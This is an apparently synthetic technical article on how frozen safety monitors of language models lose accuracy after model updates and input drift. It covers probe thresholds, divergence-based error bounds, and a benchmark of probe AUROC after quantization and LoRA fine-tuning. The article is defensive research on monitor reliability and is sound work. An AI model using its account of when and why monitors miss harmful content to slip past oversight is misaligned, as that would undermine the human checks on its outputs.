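# How deployed detectors degrade as models and inputs drift from a reference model

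## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of drift

A detector for monitoring language models is a classifier that scores a user's request, a model's answer or the model's internal state, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Companies that serve language models to the public run detectors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and researchers have built others to detect lies. An alarm may block the answer, send the conversation to a slower and more expensive check, or add a line to a log. The builder fits the detector to examples from one version of a model and one collection of inputs, and sets the threshold on that same version. Later, the developer updates the model and users start asking for different things, but the detector may well stay the same. The builder therefore measured its error rates under conditions that no longer exist. It is still an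 open question how far the real error rates move from the measured ones, and whether anyone can know this in advance.

### What a detector scores

A text classifier is a separate language model that scores text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to score each answer together with the request that led to it. Because such a classifier needs only text, a company can use the same one with several models.

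A linear probe is far smaller than a separate classifier and uses the model's own activations, the vector of numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, s = w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and the weights w and constant b are learned in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Google's Gemini for cyberattack requests. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

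The drawback is that w is meaningful only in the coordinates of the model that produced h. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) contrasts text classifiers, which are easier to reuse across models, with probes, which depend on the internal geometry of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The reference checkpoint is the one on which the builder fitted the detector and set its threshold.

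A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to rate the quality of any answer with a single number. Developers mostly use it to train other models by reinforcing high-scoring answers, but with a threshold on its score, it also becomes a detector of bad answers. Even without a threshold, it is vulnerable to drift, because developers fit it on answers from one version of a model, and training with it then changes that model.

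### Setting the threshold

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags, and its true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of target items it flags. These two rates at a given threshold are the detector's operating point.

Deployers usually choose the threshold from benign items alone. They pick an acceptable false-positive rate, score a large pool of benign items, and set the threshold so that only that share of the pool reaches it. In the first experiments in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the target rate was 1% and the pool held 1,000 benign prompts, which puts the threshold near the tenth-highest score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) explains that harmful items are left out because new attacks are hard to enumerate and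 label, while benign traffic is plentiful and comparatively stable. The detection rate is then whatever share of harmful items reaches the threshold.

The pool has to be large. Berlin's planning rule is n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error in a rough 95% interval. Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 benign items, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. With 1,000 items and a 1% target, the margin is about 63% of the target in either direction, so a measured rate of 1.5% on a fresh sample of that size is weak evidence that anything has changed.

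Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign items and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 gives an operating point of 1% false positives and 75% detection, because 1% of benign scores lie above the threshold and the mean harmful score is 0.674 above it.

Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The medical-statistics review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the AUROC for normally distributed scores as Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful (1) and benign (0) scores. In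 the example, this is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.983.

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no deployer would use because they would flag a third of all benign traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore replaced it with a version that spaces false-positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%.

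### Why deployers leave detectors alone

A frozen detector keeps its original weights and threshold after the model or the inputs change. Freezing saves work, since a new model may otherwise require collecting labelled activations, choosing a layer again, and fitting and validating another probe (Bakker and Louizos, 2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*). Other systems may also depend on the detector's scores. Berlin notes that retraining a security detector tends to change its scores, which breaks anything users have built on them, such as a rule that blocks at one score and only alerts at a lower one.

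It is less clear how often teams freeze their detectors in practice. Berlin describes security teams that retrain and redeploy constantly to keep up with attackers. Shire and Kim state that their study assumes the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen, and they make no claim about any deployed system. The frozen detector is still the right thing to measure, because even a team that retrains has to know how long it can wait between updates.

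### Model shift and input shift

A probe's score depends on the input and on the model that turns the input into activations. Model shift is a change in the monitored model's weights, numerical precision or configuration while the inputs stay the same. Input shift is a change in the inputs while the model stays the same.

Model shift comes from several routine operations:

- Quantization stores the model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 in place of 16, to make the model cheaper to run.
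- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and adapters of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.
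- Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, treats a distilled reasoning model as a successor of the base model that its developer started from.
- A new release replaces the whole model with the developer's next version, and the deployer may know little about what went into it.

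Input shift can happen without any action by the developer. New users may write in another language or work in another profession, attackers may invent a new trick, or prompts may grow longer, which Kramár and colleagues found hard for existing probes. Even between two ordinary collections of chat, the same threshold can produce different refusal or flag rates. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) set one text classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the classifier refused 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The rate can also be higher than intended. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of benign WildChat requests flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection.

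A new release often causes both shifts at once. In three of the update pairs that Shire and Kim studied, the release changed both the weights and the text wrapped around the user's prompt, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. The kind of shift also depends on the detector's position. If a text classifier scores a model's answers, a change in the model's weights affects the classifier only by changing the text it receives, which makes it an input shift for the classifier.

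### The same ranking, another operating point

Suppose an update raises every score in the worked example by 1. Benign scores now have mean 1 and harmful scores have mean 4, while the frozen threshold stays at 2.326. The false-positive rate rises to about 9.2% and detection to 95%. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, false positives fall to about 0.04% and detection to 37%. Neither shift changes the ranking of the items, so the AUROC stays the same. Shire and Kim say a detector "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

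The effect on the people who handle the alarms depends on the base rate, the share of all items that really are of the target kind. The table covers 100,000 items with a base rate of one in 1,000, so 100 items are harmful and 99,900 are benign.

| | Scores as fitted | Every score up by 1 | Every score down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 95% | 37% |
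| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 9,200 | about 44 |
| Harmful items caught, of 100 | 75 | 95 | 37 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7% | 1% | 46% |

Even before any drift, 93% of the detector's alarms are false, and after the upward shift 99% are. The downward shift is more misleading because it makes the detector look better to a reviewer. Nearly half its alarms are now correct, but it misses 63 harmful items, up from 25.

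Base rates can be lower than one in 1,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 0.01% rate, fewer than 1% of the example detector's alarms would be correct, even before any drift. Low base rates explain why *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses targets closer to 0.1% than 1%, and why its first stage is a low-compute probe that passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier and refuses nothing by itself.

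Model shift and input shift can compound. Suppose the update raises every score by 1, and a new group of users sends benign prompts that score 0.5 higher on average. The update alone raises the false positive rate from 1% to 9.2%, and the new users alone raise it from 1% to 3.4%. Together they raise it to about 20%, well beyond the sum of the two increases, because each further shift moves a denser part of the benign score distribution past the threshold. Measuring the two shifts separately and adding the results can therefore underestimate the increase in false positives.

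Detection can also fall because harmful scores move closer to benign ones. If benign scores don't change and the harmful mean drops from 3 to 2, detection falls to the same 37%, but false positives remain at 1% and the AUROC falls to 0.921. Moving the threshold would fully repair the uniform shift but doesn't help here, because the threshold is already set for a 1% false positive rate. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared the two failures on constructed scores. A pure shift lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550 without changing the AUROC, and resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal had weakened relative to noise, resetting the threshold recovered only 17 to 37% of the lost accuracy.

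### Bounded and predictable

Two properties would make a frozen detector safe to rely on, and they are easy to confuse.

Degradation is bounded if error stays at or below a ceiling for every change within a stated distance of the reference. In the worked example, distance is the size of a uniform shift in the scores. If the scores shift by at most 1 in either direction, the false-positive rate is at most 9.2% and the detector misses at most 63% of harmful items. Together these ceilings are loose, because no single shift reaches both.

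A claim about "every" update is hard to support, because even after fifty updates that did little harm, the fifty-first may be worse. The distance must also be chosen carefully. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated model updates by perturbing the vectors that a toxicity classifier takes as input. Below a drift of 0.01 the classifier lost less than 5% of its AUROC, and above 0.02 it was close to guessing, so a ceiling on the loss that holds at 0.01 is useless at twice that distance. It is also unclear how large a drift of 0.02 is. Sahoo and colleagues equate it with about one degree of rotation, but their formula for random drift adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, which would turn a vector of length 1 by some 30 degrees. Whether real updates ever drift far enough to ruin the classifier depends on which reading is right.

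Degradation is predictable if someone can forecast the error after a change, with known accuracy, before measuring it. The accuracy is known if the forecasting method has been tested on changes that weren't used to build it. "Before measuring" can mean different things. Duan forecasts the loss of AUROC from facts available before the updated model is evaluated, whereas Shire and Kim run stored benign prompts through the updated model and estimate the new false-positive rate for other prompts. They also distinguish forecasting from explaining. If a formula reproduces a false-positive rate using the mean and spread of the same scores, it can explain a change but does not forecast it.

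A detector can have one property without the other. A forecast that works for ordinary updates does not limit the error after an unusual one, and a valid upper bound can be too far above the actual error to help with planning. It may also be possible to predict only one of the false positive and detection rates. In the worked example, a deployer who finds that benign scores have risen by 1, with the same spread, can calculate the 9.2% false positive rate without new labels. The detection rate is 95% only if harmful scores also rose by 1. If they did not change, it is still 75%, and the deployer cannot tell which is true from benign prompts alone.

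## How distance from the reference model is measured, and what error bounds it gives

An upper bound on error within a given distance depends on what that distance measures. A deployer can compare inputs, activations, scores or flags from before and after a change.

Where distance is measured matters because of the data-processing inequality: passing two distributions through the same fixed step cannot move them further apart, since the step can erase differences between items but cannot make identical items differ. A distance between activations gives an error bound that holds for every probe on that layer but is usually loose, while a distance between scores gives a tighter bound for a single probe.

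P is the distribution of benign items under the reference conditions, and Q is their distribution after the change. The false-positive rate is p before the change and q after it. The formulas below also cover the detection rate if P and Q describe harmful items instead. After a model shift, a deployer can get harmful items by running stored harmful prompts through the new model, but after an input shift someone has to find and label new ones.

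### Total variation, KL and chi-squared

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of items:

TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of items. The flagged items are one such set, so their probabilities p under P and q under Q satisfy |q − p| ≤ TV(P, Q) for any detector at any threshold. The bound is loose because the set with the largest difference may have nothing to do with harm. It is also hard to use, because Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples from arbitrary distributions don't give accurate estimates of total variation or KL divergence. Almost every prompt in a large collection is unique, so two samples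 from the same source may share no prompts and look completely different.

KL divergence is the average, over items drawn from Q, of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on total variation distance (TV) from KL divergence, measured in nats, as TV ≤ √(KL/2). If a detector's false-positive rate is 1% and the KL divergence is 0.05 nats, the rate can rise by at most √0.025, or about 15.8 percentage points, to 16.8%.

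Pinsker's inequality is wasteful here because it ignores how small the original rate was. A better bound comes from applying the data-processing inequality to the flag itself, which has only two values:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

For p = 1%, the left side reaches 0.05 at q ≈ 5.5%, about a third of what Pinsker allows. The KL alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a shift that makes every flagged item 5.5 times as likely and every other item slightly less likely has a KL of 0.05 and reaches this bound. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction to a two-valued problem to keep a model's stated confidence valid under shift.

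The ceiling depends on the order of the two distributions. It is about 7.8% if the 0.05 nats refer to KL(P‖Q), the old distribution relative to the new. The binary form also gives no useful floor for a false-positive rate as low as 1%, since a KL of about 0.01 nats allows the rate to fall to zero. For rates nearer 50%, it improves little on Pinsker's inequality. If detection was 75% and the KL between the old and new harmful items is 0.05 nats, Pinsker's lower bound on detection is about 59%, and the binary form raises this to about 61%.

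The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x)

To get its bound, let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and let f(x) be 1 for flagged items and 0 for the rest. Then q − p is the average of (r − 1)(f − p) over P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of r − 1, which is √χ², times the standard deviation of f, which is √(p(1 − p)):

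|q − p| ≤ √(χ² · p(1 − p))

The allowed change shrinks more slowly than p. With χ² = 0.1, a 1% rate can rise to 4.1%, about four times its target, while a 0.1% rate can rise to 1.1%, eleven times its target. The guarantees are therefore weakest, relative to the target, for detectors with very low targets.

The worked example from the previous section, in which an update raised every score by 1, allows a direct comparison.

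| Distance between old and new benign scores | Value | Highest false-positive rate it allows |
|---|---|---|
| KL, through Pinsker | 0.5 nats | 51% |
| Total variation | 0.383 | 39% |
| KL, binary form | 0.5 nats | 22% |
| Chi-squared | 1.72 | 14% |
| Actual result | | 9.2% |

All four upper bounds are correct, but even the lowest is 50% higher than the real rate. No other set of items that held 1% of the old scores would have gained more from this shift, so the gap is not due to luck in which items the detector flags. The gap exists because many different shifts have a KL of 0.5, and the bound has to cover the worst of them.

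Cauchois and colleagues assume a maximum shift and choose a threshold strict enough for the worst case within that limit, which can greatly reduce detection. To keep the example detector at or below 1% false positives after any shift of up to 0.05 nats, a deployer would need a false-positive rate of about one in 40,000 before the shift. This requires a threshold of about 4.06, which cuts detection from 75% to about 15%. By Berlin's planning rule, estimating a rate that low to within a quarter of its value would also take about 2.6 million benign items.

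### KL between two models' answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a deployer can estimate the KL between two models' answers without labels, even though the probabilities of user prompts are unknown. The deployer draws answers from the updated model, sums ln(new probability/old probability) over the tokens of each answer, and averages the sums. The binary form then limits how much the flag rate can change for any text classifier that scores those answers.

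In practice, the bound quickly becomes useless as answers get longer, because the KL adds up across tokens. Once the total reaches ln(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for a 1% rate, the binary form allows the classifier to flag everything. Shire and Kim found that even fine-tunes of one model on the same data with different random seeds were 0.086 nats per token apart. At that distance per token, an answer reaches 4.6 nats after 54 tokens.

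We can also infer little about a probe's performance from a small KL between answers. The model computes its activations before its answers, and the data-processing inequality bounds divergence at a later step by divergence at an earlier one, not the reverse. If later layers ignore some coordinate of the activations, an update can change that coordinate without changing any answer, and a probe may give that coordinate a large weight. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL between two models' outputs can approach zero even when no linear map relates their internal representations.

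### Divergence measured with a classifier

Total variation considers every possible set of items. Ben-David and colleagues consider only the sets that some classifier in a chosen family H can pick out:

d_H(P, Q) = 2 · max over h in H of |Q(h = 1) − P(h = 1)|

If the frozen detector belongs to the class of classifiers H, its flag rate changes by at most half of d_H. A deployer can estimate d_H from unlabelled items by training a classifier to distinguish old items from new ones. If the best classifier in H misclassifies a fraction e of a balanced sample, d_H is 2(1 − 2e). For example, an error of 40% gives a d_H of 0.4, so the flag rate can change by at most 20 percentage points.

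The estimated distance depends on the family of classifiers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports different values for the same pair of datasets from a linear classifier and a nonlinear one. Training may also miss the best classifier in the family. The estimated distance is then too small, and the resulting upper bound on error may be too low.

A bound on errors, as opposed to flag rates, needs a larger family: the sets of items on which two classifiers in H disagree. The divergence over these sets is d_HΔH. With ε for the share of all items that a classifier gets wrong, benign and harmful together, the bound is:

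ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

Here λ is the smallest value of ε_old(h′) + ε_new(h′) over all classifiers h′ in H. The proof compares the detector h with h*, the classifier that attains this minimum. On the new items, the error of h is at most its rate of disagreement with h* plus the error of h*. The disagreement rate on the new items exceeds the rate on the old items by at most ½ d_HΔH. The rate on the old items is at most the sum of the two classifiers' errors on those items. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

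Even the divergence term is difficult to use in practice. According to *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning* (2019), Ben-David's team used the simpler d_H instead in its own experiments because d_HΔH is hard to estimate from data.

The term λ is a worse problem because it includes an error rate on the new items, which nobody can calculate without their labels. Suppose 2% of requests are about picking locks, and a company that used to allow them decides to treat them as harmful. The prompts are the same as before, so the divergence is zero. A frozen detector that used to pass these requests now makes an error on each of them. Any classifier that gives a prompt the same verdict each time is wrong about each of these requests either before or after the change, so λ is at least 2%. The unlabelled prompts would look the same if the company had kept its old policy. In the terms of *Not all distributional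 shifts are equal* (2024), a deployer can estimate a shift in the inputs, but a shift in the labels that go with them is not identifiable.

A small ε is also a weak guarantee for misuse detectors when harmful items are rare. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, missing every harmful item adds only 0.1 percentage points to a detector's overall error, so the detector could catch nothing and still meet a guarantee that error rises by at most one point.

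Later work tightens parts of the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that d_HΔH covers every classifier in the family when the deployer cares about only one. They train a critic to disagree with that classifier as much as possible on new data and as little as possible on old data. Their guarantee assumes that the true labels wouldn't disagree with the classifier more than the critic does. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies this as the assumption on which the guarantee depends. *ODD* (2025) gives a more general version that reintroduces a λ term.

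*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes a different term, the detector's error on old data. For a detector h, let M be the largest value, over comparison classifiers f, of f's disagreement with h on new items minus f's error on old ones. Then ε_new(h) ≤ M + λ, and computing M requires only labelled old items and unlabelled new ones. If the builder trains h to keep the corresponding quantity small on the old data, the old-error term drops out of the bound. This improves the bound little if the detector already made few errors on old data. The λ term remains, and Stavropoulos notes that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

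Measuring the label shift requires labels for the new items. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, match old items to nearby new ones by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement. Their bound adds two terms to the old error. The first is the average distance between matched items, multiplied by how steeply the model and the loss change with their inputs. The second is the average difference between the matched items' labels, multiplied by how steeply the loss changes with the label. The estimated bound followed the test error closely for predictions of enzyme stability and for coloured digits, but was looser for PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles.

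This bound is of limited use for detectors because it needs labelled items from after the change, and a deployer who has those can count the errors directly. It also assumes a loss that changes gradually with the score, whereas a flag switches abruptly at the threshold. The distance is also hard to estimate in many dimensions. Plain estimates are too high, and the excess shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions, so at 70 dimensions a thousand times more data removes about 9% of it. Chen and Xia correct for this by subtracting the distances they find between two halves of the same sample.

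### Distances between activations

The distance between two models' activations can be at its maximum even when none of a probe's decisions change. Suppose that one coordinate is always 0 in the reference checkpoint and always 1 in the updated model, that nothing else changes, and that the probe's weight on that coordinate is zero. The two sets of activations never overlap, so the total variation is 1 and the KL is infinite, but every score stays the same because the probe's scores change only when activations move along its weight vector.

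Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let X and Y hold the old and new activations, with one row per input, and subtract each column's mean. In its linear form:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the same arrangement. It needs both models' activations for the same inputs and no labels.

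Some changes that matter to a probe leave CKA unchanged. Subtracting the means removes any vector that the update adds to every activation, so CKA can stay at exactly 1 even if that vector moves every score past the threshold. It also stays at 1 if the update flips the sign of every activation, which would reverse a good probe's ranking. Shire and Kim found a CKA above 0.99 for an update that roughly tripled a probe's false-positive rate.

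CKA also doesn't reliably rank updates by size. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026), a language model learned word inflection in seven languages in turn. On maths prompts, an adapter that kept training throughout moved the activations by 97% of their original size, leaving a CKA of 0.37 with the originals. Separate adapters, merged into the model after each language, moved the activations by only 64% but left a lower CKA of 0.13. These results come from one training run, and Wu studied the model's output layer, not a detector. But the output layer, like a linear probe, is a frozen linear function of the activations, so the same warning applies to probes.

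The angle between directions is closer to what a probe uses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* subtracts the mean activation over safe prompts from the mean over unsafe prompts in each model. It divides each coordinate of both differences by that coordinate's standard deviation in the base model, then scales the results to length 1, giving v_old and v_new. The angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = v_old · v_new. This method needs labelled prompts, but stored ones are enough.

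If rotation were the only change, a probe pointing along v_old would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes. In the worked example, a rotation of 30 degrees would cut the separation from 3 to 2.6 and, with benign scores unchanged, reduce detection from 75% to about 61%. This is an estimate, not a bound, because an update can also change the size of the separation or the spread of the scores. The angle also doesn't measure a shift that moves both classes together.

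The shift in the mean benign activation does capture such a movement. Shire and Kim subtract the old mean from the new one and divide each coordinate by its pre-update standard deviation. The length ‖d‖ of the resulting vector d measures the whole movement, and w·d, with w in the same standardised coordinates, is exactly the change in the mean benign score. A deployer needs only stored benign prompts to compute either.

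The length of the shift in the mean can mislead on its own. In Shire and Kim's fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved the mean by 28.9 at the probe's layer, almost at right angles to the probe. After 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean moved only 22.3, but the shift's component along the probe was about 0.8, compared with 0.04 for Alpaca. Across layers, the false-positive rate missed its target by a typical factor of 4.6 after the safety training and 1.6 after Alpaca.

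Both shifts were nearly perpendicular to the probe, as expected in 4,096 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the probe averages 0.012 in absolute value, so a random shift changes the score on average by about an eightieth as much as a shift of the same length along the probe.

### The margin bound for a linear probe

For a model shift, the same prompt has an old activation h and a new one h + e. The frozen probe's score changes by w·(h + e) + b − (w·h + b) = w·e, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·e| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖e‖. A flag can therefore change only if the old score s was close enough to the threshold T:

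|s − T| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖e‖

Dividing the margin |s − T| by ‖w‖ gives the distance that an activation can move in any direction before its flag might change. Wu derives the same relation for a frozen output layer and calls this distance a safe radius.

If no activation moves by more than δ, the result for single prompts gives bounds on the error rates. The new false-positive rate is at most the share of old benign scores at or above T − ‖w‖δ, and the new detection rate is at least the share of old harmful scores at or above T + ‖w‖δ. In the worked example, if ‖w‖δ = 1, false positives are at most 9.2% and detection is at least 37%. The previous section gave the same figures for uniform shifts of 1 up and down, but these bounds also hold when an update shifts each prompt's score by a different amount.

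The bound requires the old scores and a limit on how far any score moves, but no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Its weakness is that the limit must hold for every prompt, and a few prompts may move much further than the rest. If a deployer knows only the root mean square change in the score, Chebyshev's inequality can limit how many prompts move a long way. With a root mean square change of 0.2, at most 4% of benign scores move by 1 or more. The false-positive ceiling then becomes 9.2% plus 4%, or 13.2%.

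A deployer who has the updated model and the stored prompts can compute w·e directly instead of using the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which gives the worst case, where every activation moves straight along the probe. The bound is useful when only a limit on the size of the movement is available, for example from an analysis of rounding errors. Neither method covers input shift, because a new prompt has no old activation to compare with.

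### Distances between scores

For a single probe, the most direct comparison is between the benign scores before and after the change. Let F(t) be the share of scores below t. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over t of |F_new(t) − F_old(t)|

The false-positive rate at a threshold t is 1 − F(t), so it changes by at most D at any threshold. Computing D requires two sets of benign scores and no harmful examples.

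The largest gap is often far from the detector's threshold. When the example's scores all rise by 1, D is 0.383, but that gap occurs at a score of 0.5, in the middle of the benign items. At the threshold of 2.326, the gap is only 0.082. This may be why a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test made a poor alarm in Shire and Kim's experiments. It flagged 96.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

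A guarantee at every threshold also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 scores, a standard 95% confidence band around the measured curve is 4.3 percentage points wide on each side, several times the 1% rate the deployer wants to protect. Narrowing the band to 0.25 points on each side takes about 295,000 scores, compared with 6,400 under Berlin's rule for a single fixed threshold. Counting flags at the threshold is a better use of the data unless the deployer expects to change the threshold later.

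The cheapest summary is the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, μ and σ. If the new scores are normally distributed, the new false-positive rate is 1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new). Without an assumption about their shape, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality still gives a ceiling when the mean is below the threshold:

q ≤ σ_new² / (σ_new² + (T − μ_new)²)

For the example's upward shift of 1, this upper bound is 36%, while the true false positive rate is 9.2%. With no shift, the bound is 16% and the true rate is 1%. The bound is loose because it uses only two numbers, which describe the bulk of the scores well but not the tail, where false positives occur.

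Shire and Kim's two-moment model uses the shape of the old scores' tail instead of assuming a normal one. It maps each old score x to μ_new + (x − μ_old) · σ_new/σ_old and counts how many mapped scores reach the threshold. The count is exact if the update only shifted and stretched the distribution. If the update changed the tail's shape, the count can be wrong by an amount that can't be determined from the mean and spread.

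## Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

The bounds in the previous section cover the worst update of a given size, so a typical update may do far less harm. To test routine updates, Duan trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after quantizing or fine-tuning the models in twelve ways.

### The benchmark

The models were Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the probes had four tasks:

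- The harmfulness probe separates harmful from benign requests in WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts.
- The high-stakes probe separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations. These prompts are synthetic, built from templates that cover the same topics in both classes.
- The privacy probe detects personal information in a text.
- The refusal probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The prompts come from XSTest, a public set of 450.

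Each task had at most 1,000 examples, with 70% used for training. Each probe reads the activations at the prompt's last token from one of six layers between the 4th and the 24th. For each layer, Duan trained five probes on different random samples of the training data.

Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization. INT8 stores weights in 8 bits, and NF4 stores them in 4. GPTQ and AWQ also compress only the weights, but use sample data to decide how to round them. W8A8 stores both weights and activations in 8 bits. Three other updates are LoRA adapters, one trained to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests, and one to remove personal information from text. Another three are the same adapters after merging, which adds them permanently to the original weights instead of computing them separately. The last is QLoRA, which trains an adapter (here, a safety adapter)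 on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

Two models, four tasks, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Gemma had no public checkpoints for GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8, which removed 360 cells and left 2,520.

Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. A cell counts only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 cells met this condition. A "big drop" is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC. An "operational failure" is a probe whose AUROC ends below 0.70, regardless of its starting value.

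| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Big drops are much more common after fine-tuning than after quantization, whichever cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07 defines a big drop. Fewer than 7% of quantization cells cross the cutoff, compared with more than 35% of cells in every fine-tuning family.

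### How safe quantization is

No probe failed in 840 quantization cells, but those cells come from only seven quantized models. Four were quantized with INT8 or NF4, and three were versions of Qwen quantized with the other methods. Probes on the same quantized model tend to succeed or fail together. If the seven models were a random sample, zero failures would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about a third of quantized models breaking at least one such probe.

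Other measurements also show that 8-bit quantization usually does little harm. In *Silent Alarm* (2026), INT8 changed the AUROC of a danger-recognition score by less than 0.011 in every model, while 4-bit weights had far more uneven effects. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), even 4-bit quantization had a small effect, reducing the separation of harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations.

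Quantization usually does not harm frozen probes, but Bakker and Louizos found an exception. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, frozen probes for the XSTest task lost 0.036 of AUROC under NF4 and 0.023 under INT8, averaged over six layers. On the 7B model, the loss was below 0.005. The 3B model's loss was concentrated in one layer. If nearly all of it was there, that layer's probe lost between 0.14 and 0.22, enough to badly damage a deployed detector that used it.

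### What fine-tuning does

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells also contain less evidence than 1,680 independent results would, because they come from only eight training runs. Each of the two models had three LoRA adapters and one QLoRA adapter. Duan also included merged versions, which add no new runs, to check whether losses came from the changed weights or from the way the adapter is served. The merged and unmerged versions gave almost identical results, and only three matched cells had a big drop in one version but not the other.

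Duan also trained the safety adapter with three random seeds to rule out one unlucky run. All three did similar damage, but the median change in AUROC differed between seeds by up to 0.024. That spread is large compared with the typical LoRA loss of 0.037, so the figure for any single adapter is rough. Some other experiments found much smaller losses. Shire and Kim's LoRA runs had a median loss of about 0.009, and distillation barely degraded the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

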